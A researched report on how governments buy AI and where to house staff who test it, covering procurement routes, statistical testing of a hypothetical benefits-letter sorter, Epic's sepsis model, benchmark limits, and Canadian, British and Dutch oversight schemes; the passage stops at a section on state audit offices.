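# Where governments should place in-house technical capacity to evaluate the AI they deploy

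## How AI enters government and who could check it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, answer questions from the public, check travellers' faces at airports and search public contracts for signs of fraud. Companies train nearly all of the leading models, so a public body usually buys access from the developer or an intermediary. The officials who deploy the product are still responsible for its effects on people, and someone has to test it to find out what those effects are. A government has in-house technical capacity when it employs people who can do that testing and who have the tools, data and access they need. Governments have put these people in very different places and disagree about which is best.

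Government use of AI has grown quickly, though the figures are rough. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks its members which parts of government use AI. Its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 31 of 36 countries used AI for internal administration in the 2025 survey, up from 23 of 33 two years earlier, and 27 of 36 used it in public services, up from 22 of 33. The survey counts a country with one chatbot the same as a country with a thousand tools, and it covers use only up to the end of 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part.

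Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for US federal agencies, collects an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the rise over 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 per cent. The two figures differ because OMB first counted 1,757 uses for 2024 and later about 2,130.

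Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting and not its actual use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Even without NASA, the government would have added about 1,000 entries. Many entries are still plans. Agencies had piloted or deployed 1,818 of the 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Growth is fastest in generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, found that 11 agencies went from 32 such uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

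On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order applies to new official material and leaves existing laws, contracts and earlier documents unchanged. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. "Super Intelligence" in a federal notice can therefore refer to mail-sorting software, although in the technology industry the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. The White House is to propose a new legal definition, so the scope may change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella,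 2026) found that agencies mix the two terms for now, sometimes on a single web page.

### Model, system and use

Suppose a benefits office gets 1,000 letters a day and buys a tool that sorts them by urgency. "The AI" could refer to three different things here, and people who argue about whether it works often mean different ones.

A developer produces the model by training an algorithm on a large body of data. Here it is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The developer did not make it for benefits offices, and thousands of other customers use it too.

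The system is the product built around the model. Scanning software turns each letter into text. The model gets a standing instruction that defines what the office considers urgent, such as an eviction date or a parent who cannot buy food. More code turns the model's answer into a score from one to five and places the letter in a queue.

The use is the task the office gives the product. Here, staff open items scored five the same day and leave those scored one for up to three weeks.

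Each of these can fail while the others work. The model may handle English well but Somali badly. The scanner may drop everything after the second page, so an eviction notice on page three never reaches the model. Or both may work as designed, but the office causes harm by letting low-scoring letters wait three weeks when it used to open every letter within four days.

An office can learn little about a sorter from a single score supplied by the vendor. Say 50 of the day's 1,000 letters are urgent. A sorter that marks every letter "not urgent" is 95 per cent accurate but misses all 50 people in trouble. Another sorter catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly marks 100 ordinary letters as urgent. Its 105 mistakes bring its accuracy down to 89.5 per cent, but any sensible office would prefer it. How much the five missed letters matter depends on how long letters at the bottom of the queue wait, which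 only the office knows.

American rules also attach their strictest duties to uses of AI. OMB calls a use high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Drafting the canteen newsletter would not be high-impact, even with the same model that sorts the benefits letters. Whether sorting the letters qualifies depends on how much staff rely on the model's ranking, and the office judges its own reliance.

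### Four routes in

The simplest way to get the letter sorter is a direct licence, which the office, or a central buyer on its behalf, signs with the company that sells the product. The US Department of Homeland Security bought its face-matching software this way, with a fixed-price order, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buyer, reported agreements that gave every agency access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The administration later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. With a direct licence, the office at least knows whom to ask about the product and has a contract in which it can demand answers.

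On a shared government platform, one public body arranges access to several models for the others, as GSA does with its USAi service. The benefits office would write its own instructions for sorting letters and run them on whichever model the platform offers, and it might never speak to the developer. The platform's staff can test a model once for everyone, but they have not seen the letters and may not know that anyone is using their chat tool to rank them.

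Often the seller is a contractor who has built a product on someone else's model. The office signs with the contractor, and the contractor has its own terms with the developer, which the office may never see. Press reports cited by Brookings describe the Pentagon using Anthropic's Claude this way, through its contract with the data company Palantir. Most entries in the American inventory do not state who developed the tool, but contractors had a part in 72 per cent of the deployed uses that do. If our letter sorter came from a contractor, the firm could swap the underlying model for a cheaper one, and the caseworker's screen would look the same.

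In the last route, a vendor adds AI to software that the office already owns. GAO found that GSA had bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA hadn't requested. Similarly, an update might add a "sort by priority" button to the correspondence system that the benefits office has run for eight years. Without a tender, there is no point at which anyone would normally ask for evidence. GAO acknowledges that agencies get new capabilities faster when vendors take the lead, but warns that a purchase without terms written for AI leaves an agency more exposed to unexpected costs and to "model drift", its term for reliability that falls over time.

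AI that enters by this route is also the hardest to count. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify on a form that they have common commercial AI products, and they list a use individually only if it is high-impact, so the inventory misses much everyday AI. An OMB official said at an industry event in 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. Some agencies published separate lists of their commercial products for the first time, including AI in Adobe's programs and on iPhones.

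### What the vendor hands over

A buyer who asks for evidence will normally get benchmark scores, a system card and security certificates. Benchmark scores are a model's results on standard sets of test questions, which let a buyer compare one developer's model with another's. They measure the model's general performance, and no standard benchmark includes a benefits office's post. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the limits it knows of. It mostly covers the model and the developer's own safeguards, so it will not cover the scanner, the scoring code or the instruction about eviction dates that a contractor added afterwards. Security certificates, such as an approval under FedRAMP, the American scheme for vetting cloud services, record that an assessor has examined how the company protects data. They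 do not show whether a sorter puts eviction notices near the top of the pile.

Vendors withhold more than they disclose. They rarely release the training data, the full results of their internal tests or the complaints of other customers. Most also withhold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The model runs on the company's servers, and the office sends text in and gets text back. The company can change the model, and the customer may hear little about it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since weights are a company's main asset and a detailed list of weaknesses is useful to attackers. But buyers also sign contracts without securing the rights they need. Officials at the US disaster agency FEMA told GAO that they could not share a damage-assessment tool's output with other agencies and the states because they had not obtained the rights to it when they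 awarded the contract.

Some governments avoid part of the problem by running open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, on their own machines. This lets them control the version and keep their data in-house, although the developer may still not disclose what it trained the model on.

The office can learn a lot about the tool without any of the vendor's secrets. It could take 2,000 old letters that experienced caseworkers have already sorted, run them through the tool and see where the results differ. This requires the vendor's permission to test, some assurance that the version tested is the version the office will get, and someone who knows how to set up the comparison, who is often the hardest of the three to find.

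### Five places to put the people who check

Such people are scarce. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* names skills gaps as the most common obstacle to AI in government, and cites Britain's National Audit Office, which found that 70 per cent of government bodies called skills a barrier. It also describes a vicious circle in which a government without skilled staff relies on outsourcing, and then lacks the knowledge to judge what vendors offer. In the American review, officials from all five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. A team at the Department of Veterans Affairs that was buying a tool to speed up benefits decisions struggled to write the criteria for choosing between bidders. Only 11 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey audit AI systems once they are in service.

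No government has enough evaluators to put a good team in every benefits office, so each must choose which organisation will house them. The five main candidates differ in what makes scrutiny effective, such as access, skill, independence and the power to stop a use of AI.

A central digital agency sets digital standards or runs shared technology for the whole government. Britain's Government Digital Service is one.

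A chief AI officer is the official accountable for a department's use of AI and, in the United States, for its compliance with the federal AI risk rules. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, so its chief AI officer has an unusually heavy workload.

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models for serious risks, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute.

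A procurement office writes and awards government contracts, so it can make testing a condition of the sale. In the US federal government, that office is the General Services Administration (GSA), which both buys AI and runs the USAi platform.

An operating agency serves the public directly, and it has real cases and staff who know the consequences of a mistake. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, pays sickness and parental benefits and is large enough to do technical work for other agencies too.

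## What counts as real technical scrutiny

Suppose the benefits office has bought its letter sorter, and someone asks the project manager whether it works. The manager can show a security certificate, a lawyer's approval and a survey in which most staff say they like the tool. These are all worth having, but nobody has compared the sorter's answers with the correct ones, so nobody knows how many eviction notices it misses.

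Technical scrutiny means testing by people who have access to the system and to realistic cases, the skill to design a test and interpret its result, independence from the seller and the project's promoters, the power to stop or change the use, and a duty to test again after each update. Official guidance covers most of this list. In 2025 Mibin Boban of Britain's Government Digital Service wrote *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for testers across the British public sector. It calls for realistic test conditions, a go or no-go decision before launch, an emergency stop and new tests whenever the model changes. It is less strict about independence, since outside assessors take part only "where applicable".

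### What goes wrong without each condition

Evaluators who lack access to the finished system test something else. They could paste 50 letters into the developer's public chatbot, get sensible answers and miss that the office's scanner drops everything after page two. Small differences in the set-up can also change the results. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a study of AI programming tools, the better of two software wrappers for one model can be the worse one for another, so buyers should test the exact combination they will run. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared 39 language models for German public administration on behalf of the Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company. When they reworded the instruction for one summarising task, some of the 15 models in that trial moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking.

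Evaluators also need the office's real letters, including handwritten ones and ones where the claimant mentions an eviction in a postscript. Many of these letters contain medical details, so evaluators need a secure machine to store them on.

A lack of skill is harder to notice, because an unskilled test still produces a number. If all the test letters come from one week in August, the test will miss the winter heating claims. If the answer key comes from the sorter's own past decisions, the sorter will get full marks. Many testers now have a second AI model mark the answers, which saves a lot of work, but its marking needs checking. When Dalerci and colleagues had three models mark the same answers, the models' agreement met the usual standard on only one of five measures. They add that people who mark such answers often agree no better, so human marking needs checking too.

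Independence matters even when everyone is honest. A vendor chooses which letters to test on and what counts as urgent. An official who has promised the minister a launch in March may leave out the faxed letters, reasoning that the office is phasing out faxes anyway, and the score goes up three points. Someone with no stake in the launch would probably keep the faxes in. But the people who know best what an urgent letter looks like work in the office that wants the tool, while a statistician from another agency may need weeks to learn why a broken boiler is urgent in January and routine in June. Much of the disagreement about where evaluators should sit is about how to weigh independence against knowledge of the office's work.

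Evaluators need power over how the AI is used, or a bad result leads only to a memo. That power can include partial limits, such as keeping the sorter away from handwritten letters or requiring a person to open everything it scores one or two. Boban suggests that offices measure how long a full shutdown takes. An office also needs a fallback, because it can't really switch the sorter off if it has moved the caseworkers who used to open the post to other jobs. Boban also warns that staff meant to catch an AI's mistakes may slowly lose the skill to do it.

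Finally, test results go out of date because vendors change their models, and benefit rules and claimants change too. Retesting has to be a duty with a set date and a named person responsible, since nobody has a reason to check a tool that seems to be working.

### Checks that a useless sorter can pass

The sorter that marks every letter "not urgent" would do quite well in most of the reviews that a government normally carries out.

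The useless sorter leaks no data, so it passes its security authorisation. It can also pass a legal review, which covers whether the office may process the letters, whether it has told the public and whether a human takes the final decision on each claim. Some laws and rules, such as the American ones for high-impact AI, do require tests, but a lawyer who finds a test report in the file may not be able to tell whether it is any good.

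The satisfaction pilot is the most misleading of the three because it surveys staff but not the tenants whose letters are still waiting. Twenty staff use the sorter for six weeks and then fill in a questionnaire. They correctly report that the queue is calmer and that the red flags have stopped.

Security, compliance and usability checks find real problems. A sorter that catches every eviction notice but leaks medical records has still failed. Boban's framework lists these three qualities separately from correct functioning, and each of the four has its own tests. An office makes a mistake when it treats passing those three kinds of test as evidence that the system works correctly.

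### Testing 400 letters

Say the vendor claims the sorter is 95 per cent accurate. The office draws 400 letters at random from last year's post and has two experienced caseworkers agree on a score from one to five for each. The sorter gives the same score for 352 of them, so its accuracy on this sample is 88 per cent.

A different sample of 400 letters would have given a slightly different result, so the office needs a margin of error. It multiplies the share sorted correctly by the share sorted wrongly (0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056), divides by the number of letters (0.000264) and takes the square root (0.016). The result is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that will cover the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. Here the margin is 3.2 points, so the sorter's accuracy on the office's post is between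 about 85 and 91 per cent.

The sorter got 352 of the 400 letters right, so the vendor's claim of 95 per cent accuracy fails. A sorter that accurate would get about 380 right, and would score 352 or lower less than once in a million tests. The vendor may still have been honest if it tested on neater letters from somewhere else.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which here means accuracy on these 400 letters, from generalised accuracy, which means accuracy on the much larger pool of similar letters. The office cares about generalised accuracy because it will never sort these 400 letters again. The square-root formula is valid for generalised accuracy, provided that the letters are a fair sample of the pool. If a clerk took the top 400 from the nearest cabinet, the formula would still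 produce a margin, but the margin would be meaningless. NIST also recommends running each question more than once, since a language model can give the same letter different scores, which is a problem in itself.

If 50 in every 1,000 letters are urgent, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 urgent ones. A sorter that catches 18 of them scores 90 per cent, but with so few letters the true figure could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. (This range comes from a corrected formula, because the simple one is unreliable on samples this small.) The office should therefore also test the sorter on another 200 or so letters that it already knows were urgent, and report that result separately. A 90 per cent score on 200 letters would have a margin of error of about four points.

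### A gap between two groups

Forty of the 400 letters are in Somali, and the sorter gets 32 of them right, or 80 per cent. It gets 320 of the other 360 right, or 89 per cent, a nine-point gap that looks like discrimination.

To get the margin on a gap, the office multiplies the share of letters sorted correctly by the share sorted incorrectly and divides by the number of letters for each group, as before. It then adds the two results, takes the square root and doubles it, which gives a margin of about 13 points. Somali contributes 0.0040 to the sum and the rest only 0.0003, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 Somali letters. The sorter could be anywhere from 22 points worse on Somali letters to 4 points better, so the office can't yet conclude that it does worse on them or that it treats both groups alike.

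The office can work out in advance how many letters it needs to test whether the gap is real. For each group, it multiplies the share right by the share wrong. It adds the two results (0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26), multiplies the sum by 7.84, and divides by the square of the gap (0.089 × 0.089 = 0.0079). This gives about 250 letters per group. The 7.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap if it is real and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it is not. The office already has 360 letters from the larger group, so it needs a little over 200 more in Somali, or about two days' post if one letter in ten is in Somali. If two caseworkers each spend five minutes on every new letter, they will need roughly 36 hours in total.

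Halving the gap that a test needs to detect quadruples the number of letters required. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates that the smallest difference between two systems that a test of 100 cases can reliably detect is roughly 17 points. A test on 100 letters can show that a sorter is terrible, but it can't reliably show which of two decent sorters is better.

### When the vendor updates the model

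Three months later the vendor switches to a newer model, and the office tests it on the same 400 letters. The new model gets 360 right, so accuracy rises from 88 to 90 per cent.

Because both versions have sorted the same letters, the office can compare their results letter by letter. Suppose the new version gets 24 letters right that the old one got wrong, and gets 16 wrong that the old one got right. The results for the other 360 letters did not change, so they don't help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the 40 changed letters would split about evenly, but a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would still come up by chance about one time in four, so the office has no good evidence of an improvement.

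The evaluators next read the 16 newly wrong letters and find that 11 are in Somali, while none of the newly correct letters are. The score for Somali has dropped from 32 out of 40 to 21, even though the average has risen. This time 40 letters are enough to show a real drop, because chance alone would produce a split of eleven to nothing only about once in a thousand times. Someone now has to be able to send the Somali letters back to human readers that afternoon.

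The office must also find out when the vendor updates the system. The contract can require the vendor to give notice, and the office can run a small fixed batch of letters every week to catch unannounced changes. It should keep the answer key from the vendor and bar the vendor from training on the letters. It should also replace some of the letters from time to time, since benefit rules change and a vendor's model may come to fit an old test too well. Methods for monitoring a system between full tests are less settled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, describe the field's best practices and even its terminology as nascent.

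### The sepsis model

Hospitals provide a well-documented case of an outside test that contradicted a vendor. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also supplied a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had the model.

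Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the result in 2021. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The team used a definition of sepsis close to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of six, it missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552), even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. A doctor who followed the alerts would have had to examine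 eight patients to find one with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the difference to definitions. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by picking up what doctors have already noticed. The two sides disagreed about what the model was supposed to predict, but Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic's customers had received only Epic's definition.

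Epic disputed the study and argued for a higher alert threshold, according to Healthcare IT News. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, a tradeoff police also face when they set the match threshold for face recognition. The area under the curve is calculated across all possible thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have raised the 0.63.

Later studies mostly supported the critics. When Michigan researchers tested the model using only data from before a patient had received any treatment or tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Across nine hospitals, the model performed worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital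 factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. This time the four sites got 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. Doctors were already using its alerts during the study, which may have influenced whom they treated for sepsis and slightly inflated the model's scores.

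Hospitals benefit from testing even a good model themselves, because the right alert setting can differ between them. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients at Emory's setting, and Michigan's setting would have overwhelmed Emory's nurses with alerts.

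All four health systems, including Michigan's, relied on the old model for alerts until they installed the new version. Michigan did so in late 2024, about three years after Singh's study. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old model. Singh's team had access, skill and independence, but other hospitals decided for themselves whether to switch the model off.

### Why benchmark scores predict local results poorly

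The benchmark scores that come with a language model are even less relevant to the buyer's own cases than Epic's figures were. One reason is that few benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found that fewer than 10 per cent did. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, the kind of check that kept the benefits office from reading too much into a two-point gain. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks and found no test of AI agents that was at once realistic, covered a whole process, concerned the public sector and measured what public bodies must care about.

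A benchmark's name can also mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same quality ranked the models in the same order. Tests of safety qualities often did not. The accuracy score on BBQ, a well-known bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new commercial model, so an official who reads it as evidence of fair treatment may be looking at a measure of general reasoning ability.

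Benchmarks also leave out the people who use the product. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and did worse than a control group that mostly used web searches or what they already knew. Some left out symptoms, and others ignored correct suggestions. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but an office would have to try them with its own staff to find out. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 cases from schools, health care and software engineering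 in which strong scores often failed to bring practical benefits. We can't infer how common the problem is from these cases, because they include only those that somebody thought worth documenting.

A system's good record at another customer may not help much either. In *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), a study of an AI hiring platform, models that predicted hiring outcomes well at the firm that supplied their training data (an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.91) did about as well as chance at other firms (0.47 to 0.51). Hiring may be an extreme case, because two firms can want quite different people, but two benefits offices can also disagree about which letters are urgent.

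Some evidence is more favourable to public benchmarks. Models are often suspected of doing well on them because they saw the questions in training. But in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public half and a secret half, 47 model configurations scored almost identically on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. That counts against prior exposure as the main explanation, though both halves contain the same kind of question and neither resembles government work such as a benefits letter. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that scores fell significantly while the ranking of models stayed fairly stable.

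The German results support the same conclusion. When Dalerci and colleagues added their own administrative documents to public test data, the new model rankings correlated closely with the old ones, at 0.91 for summaries and 0.88 for question answering. Yet 12 of the 39 models moved five places or more on summaries, and 16 did on question answering. Some of this movement was noise, as one of the German sets had only 40 documents. In question answering, the top model was statistically indistinguishable from the 15 below it, so a buyer could reasonably choose among those 16 on price or energy use.

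Benchmarks are a sensible way to draw up a shortlist but a poor way to decide whether a product is good enough for the job. That decision depends on how high the score is, and scores change when the questions do. NIST's draft *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) begins to address this second decision by describing how organisations can build tests around their own goals.

### Do low-risk tools need all this?

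The team that drafts the canteen newsletter could fairly object that five conditions are too many. Evaluators are scarce, and any time they spend on the newsletter is taken from the letter sorter. Strict rules can also backfire if staff who have waited four months for approval start pasting text into a free chatbot on their phones. NIST makes some allowance for such constraints in its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), where it accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation but considers them particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

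The objection is right about how much testing to do, but the five conditions don't fix the amount. Take a tool that suggests headings for internal reports. A colleague from another team, with the authority to reject it, could meet all five conditions by trying it on 30 real reports in an afternoon and repeating the test when the version changes. If all 30 come out well, the true failure rate is probably below 10 per cent (three divided by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit). That rate is fine for headings, but for the letter sorter, a 10 per cent failure rate on urgent letters would mean missing five people in trouble every day.

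Some tools need even less testing. Whoever writes the newsletter reads every draft and corrects the mistakes before anyone else sees them, so ordinary use is already a kind of test. The letter sorter's errors are harder to see, because an eviction notice wrongly given a score of one sits at the bottom of the queue and looks like everything else there. Whether the user can see the errors is probably a better guide to how much testing a tool needs than how harmless it sounds. Boban ties the depth of testing to the possible impact, but still wants lighter checks on low-risk tools before deployment.

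The team that wants to use a tool usually decides whether it is low-risk. Staff may also start using the tool for something its brief test didn't cover, such as summarising claimants' letters with an assistant tested for writing newsletters. An office can test low-risk tools lightly, provided that someone outside the project checks the classification and reviews it when the use changes.

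## Oversight by self-assessment, public registers and outside auditors

The outsider who checks the letter sorter need not be a civil servant, and there is a reasonable case that a government can manage without its own evaluators. Good testers are scarce, and a benefits office can seldom outbid a technology company for one. The vendor already employs several, and they know the model better than any customer will. If officials don't want the vendor to assess its own model, they can hire an auditor, as companies do for their accounts. If every office has to publish which AI it uses, reporters and researchers will go through the list, and officials who expect that will take more care. On this view, a government needs a good self-assessment form, a public register and a budget for auditors, and a standing team of testers would be an expensive way to repeat other people's work.

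Governments have tried each of these substitutes, so the argument can face some evidence.

### Canada's questionnaire

In Canada a federal department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it launches an automated system that makes or supports decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The sections on data (55 points) and on the effects on people (52) weigh most. They then answer 41 questions about their precautions, worth up to 77 points. The risk score, as a share of 169, places the system on one of four levels, and the level determines what else the department has to do. These are the main differences in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive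 on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Share of the maximum risk score | Outside experts | Final decision on a case | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None required |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide alone | None required |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

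If the benefits office scores its letter sorter at 95 out of 169 risk points (56 per cent), the sorter is at Level III. If the office also earns at least 62 of the 77 points for precautions (80 per cent), the rules take 15 per cent off the risk score. That lowers the score to about 81 points (48 per cent) and moves the sorter to Level II, where the top official doesn't have to approve it.

Missing information can have the same effect. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. They therefore get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but unknown risks also add as little as possible to the score. If the contractor won't explain how it trained the sorter, and the unanswered questions are worth 12 points, the score drops from 95 to 83, or 49 per cent. That again puts the sorter in Level II, this time because the office knows less about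 what it bought.

One published assessment covers a Canadian tool quite like our sorter, which helps staff decide which claims to handle first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the tool a risk score of 30, or 18 per cent on the present scale. At Level I, it needed no outside expert and no notice to claimants. That may be the right level. Officers do recalculate a file when a claimant asks about it, but claimants who don't know that software helped handle their claims have little reason to ask.

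The form still does some good. Departments complete it when design begins and again before launch, and publish the final version, so the public can see which risks officials thought of. They must consult lawyers early and test for bias at every impact level. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that they must do a new assessment after a significant change to a system. These rules don't require anyone outside the department to run the system.

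### An expert who reads the file

Canada adds a peer reviewer for systems rated Level II or higher. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer normally needs at least five years of relevant experience and may come from another public body, a university, a campaign group or a private firm. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The reviewer checks the department's answers to the questionnaire, reads the supporting documents and writes a report. The department publishes the report or a plain summary before launch.

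The guide is stricter about reviewers' independence than Britain's testing framework. It lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns that two departments that review each other's systems may look too friendly.

Access is the weaker part, because reviewers assess the documentation "without necessarily replicating the outputs" and get access to the model "where possible". A professor could therefore approve the letter sorter without testing it on a single letter. The professor would look for evidence that the office had tested the sorter, and might well notice that the sample came entirely from August. It would be much harder to discover that the scanner drops everything after page two, because the office can't document a fault it hasn't noticed.

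The reviewer also has limited power. The department chooses the reviewer, and the report goes to the senior official who runs the programme. That official can reject a recommendation and proceed after giving reasons, which the guide only encourages the department to publish.

The directive gives the Canadian state a strong legal position towards vendors. Departments that buy proprietary software must keep every released version and retain the right to test it, or to let outsiders test it, for a specific audit, investigation or court case. Many buyers elsewhere lack that right. Someone competent is still needed to use it, and the wording suits an inquiry after something has gone wrong better than a routine check before launch.

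### What the registers leave out

Britain relies more on public disclosure. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record of each tool in scope, covering what the tool does, who is responsible for it, how staff use its output and what risks have been identified. The standard is mandatory for central departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to follow it and allows exemptions, for example where publication would harm someone's commercial interests.

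UK public bodies published algorithmic transparency records slowly at first, then faster. In May 2025 the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* announced 36 new records, including one for a tool that suggests which vehicle-testing garages inspectors should visit. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later total of 125. A private site, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, counts 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of just under two each.

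It is hard to work out how many tools are missing. The British government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool in scope that departments had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover tools that departments had overlooked, or tools in the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments. Those bodies do much of the work that affects people directly, such as inspecting garages.

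The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register at the end of 2022. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit, the state's independent auditor, asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, including experiments, but only 5 per cent of these, or about 22, were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and for 35 per cent of those in use, they didn't know whether the system performed as expected.

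Even the count of 433 is self-reported, because it comes from the organisations' answers to the Court. It probably misses some tools, such as an AI feature that arrived in an update to old software. The register also held several hundred entries by then, but these included municipal systems and simple rule-based calculations, so its total did not show how much central government AI was missing, and someone had to ask the organisations.

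Australia has a lighter requirement but a similar problem. Since February 2025 most federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the university research centre ADM+S, reported that many of the statements were hard to find or had little substance. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported at about the same time that the government had scrapped a promised advisory body on AI.

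Publicity can still work. From 2012, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simple risk score to choose students for home visits that checked whether they lived away from their parents. In 2023 journalists reported that students from migrant families were strongly over-represented among those accused of fraud. DUO stopped using the score. The government then hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded in 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated. The government later set aside 61 million euros for compensation. This is good evidence that outsiders catch careless offices. But the journalists' investigation began with students and their lawyers, not from a register entry, and the score had been in use for eleven years.

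### When a state auditor looks inside

PwC worked for the government whose conduct it was examining. A national audit office is in a stronger position because it has a legal right to see documents and systems, and the body it audits cannot choose or dismiss it.

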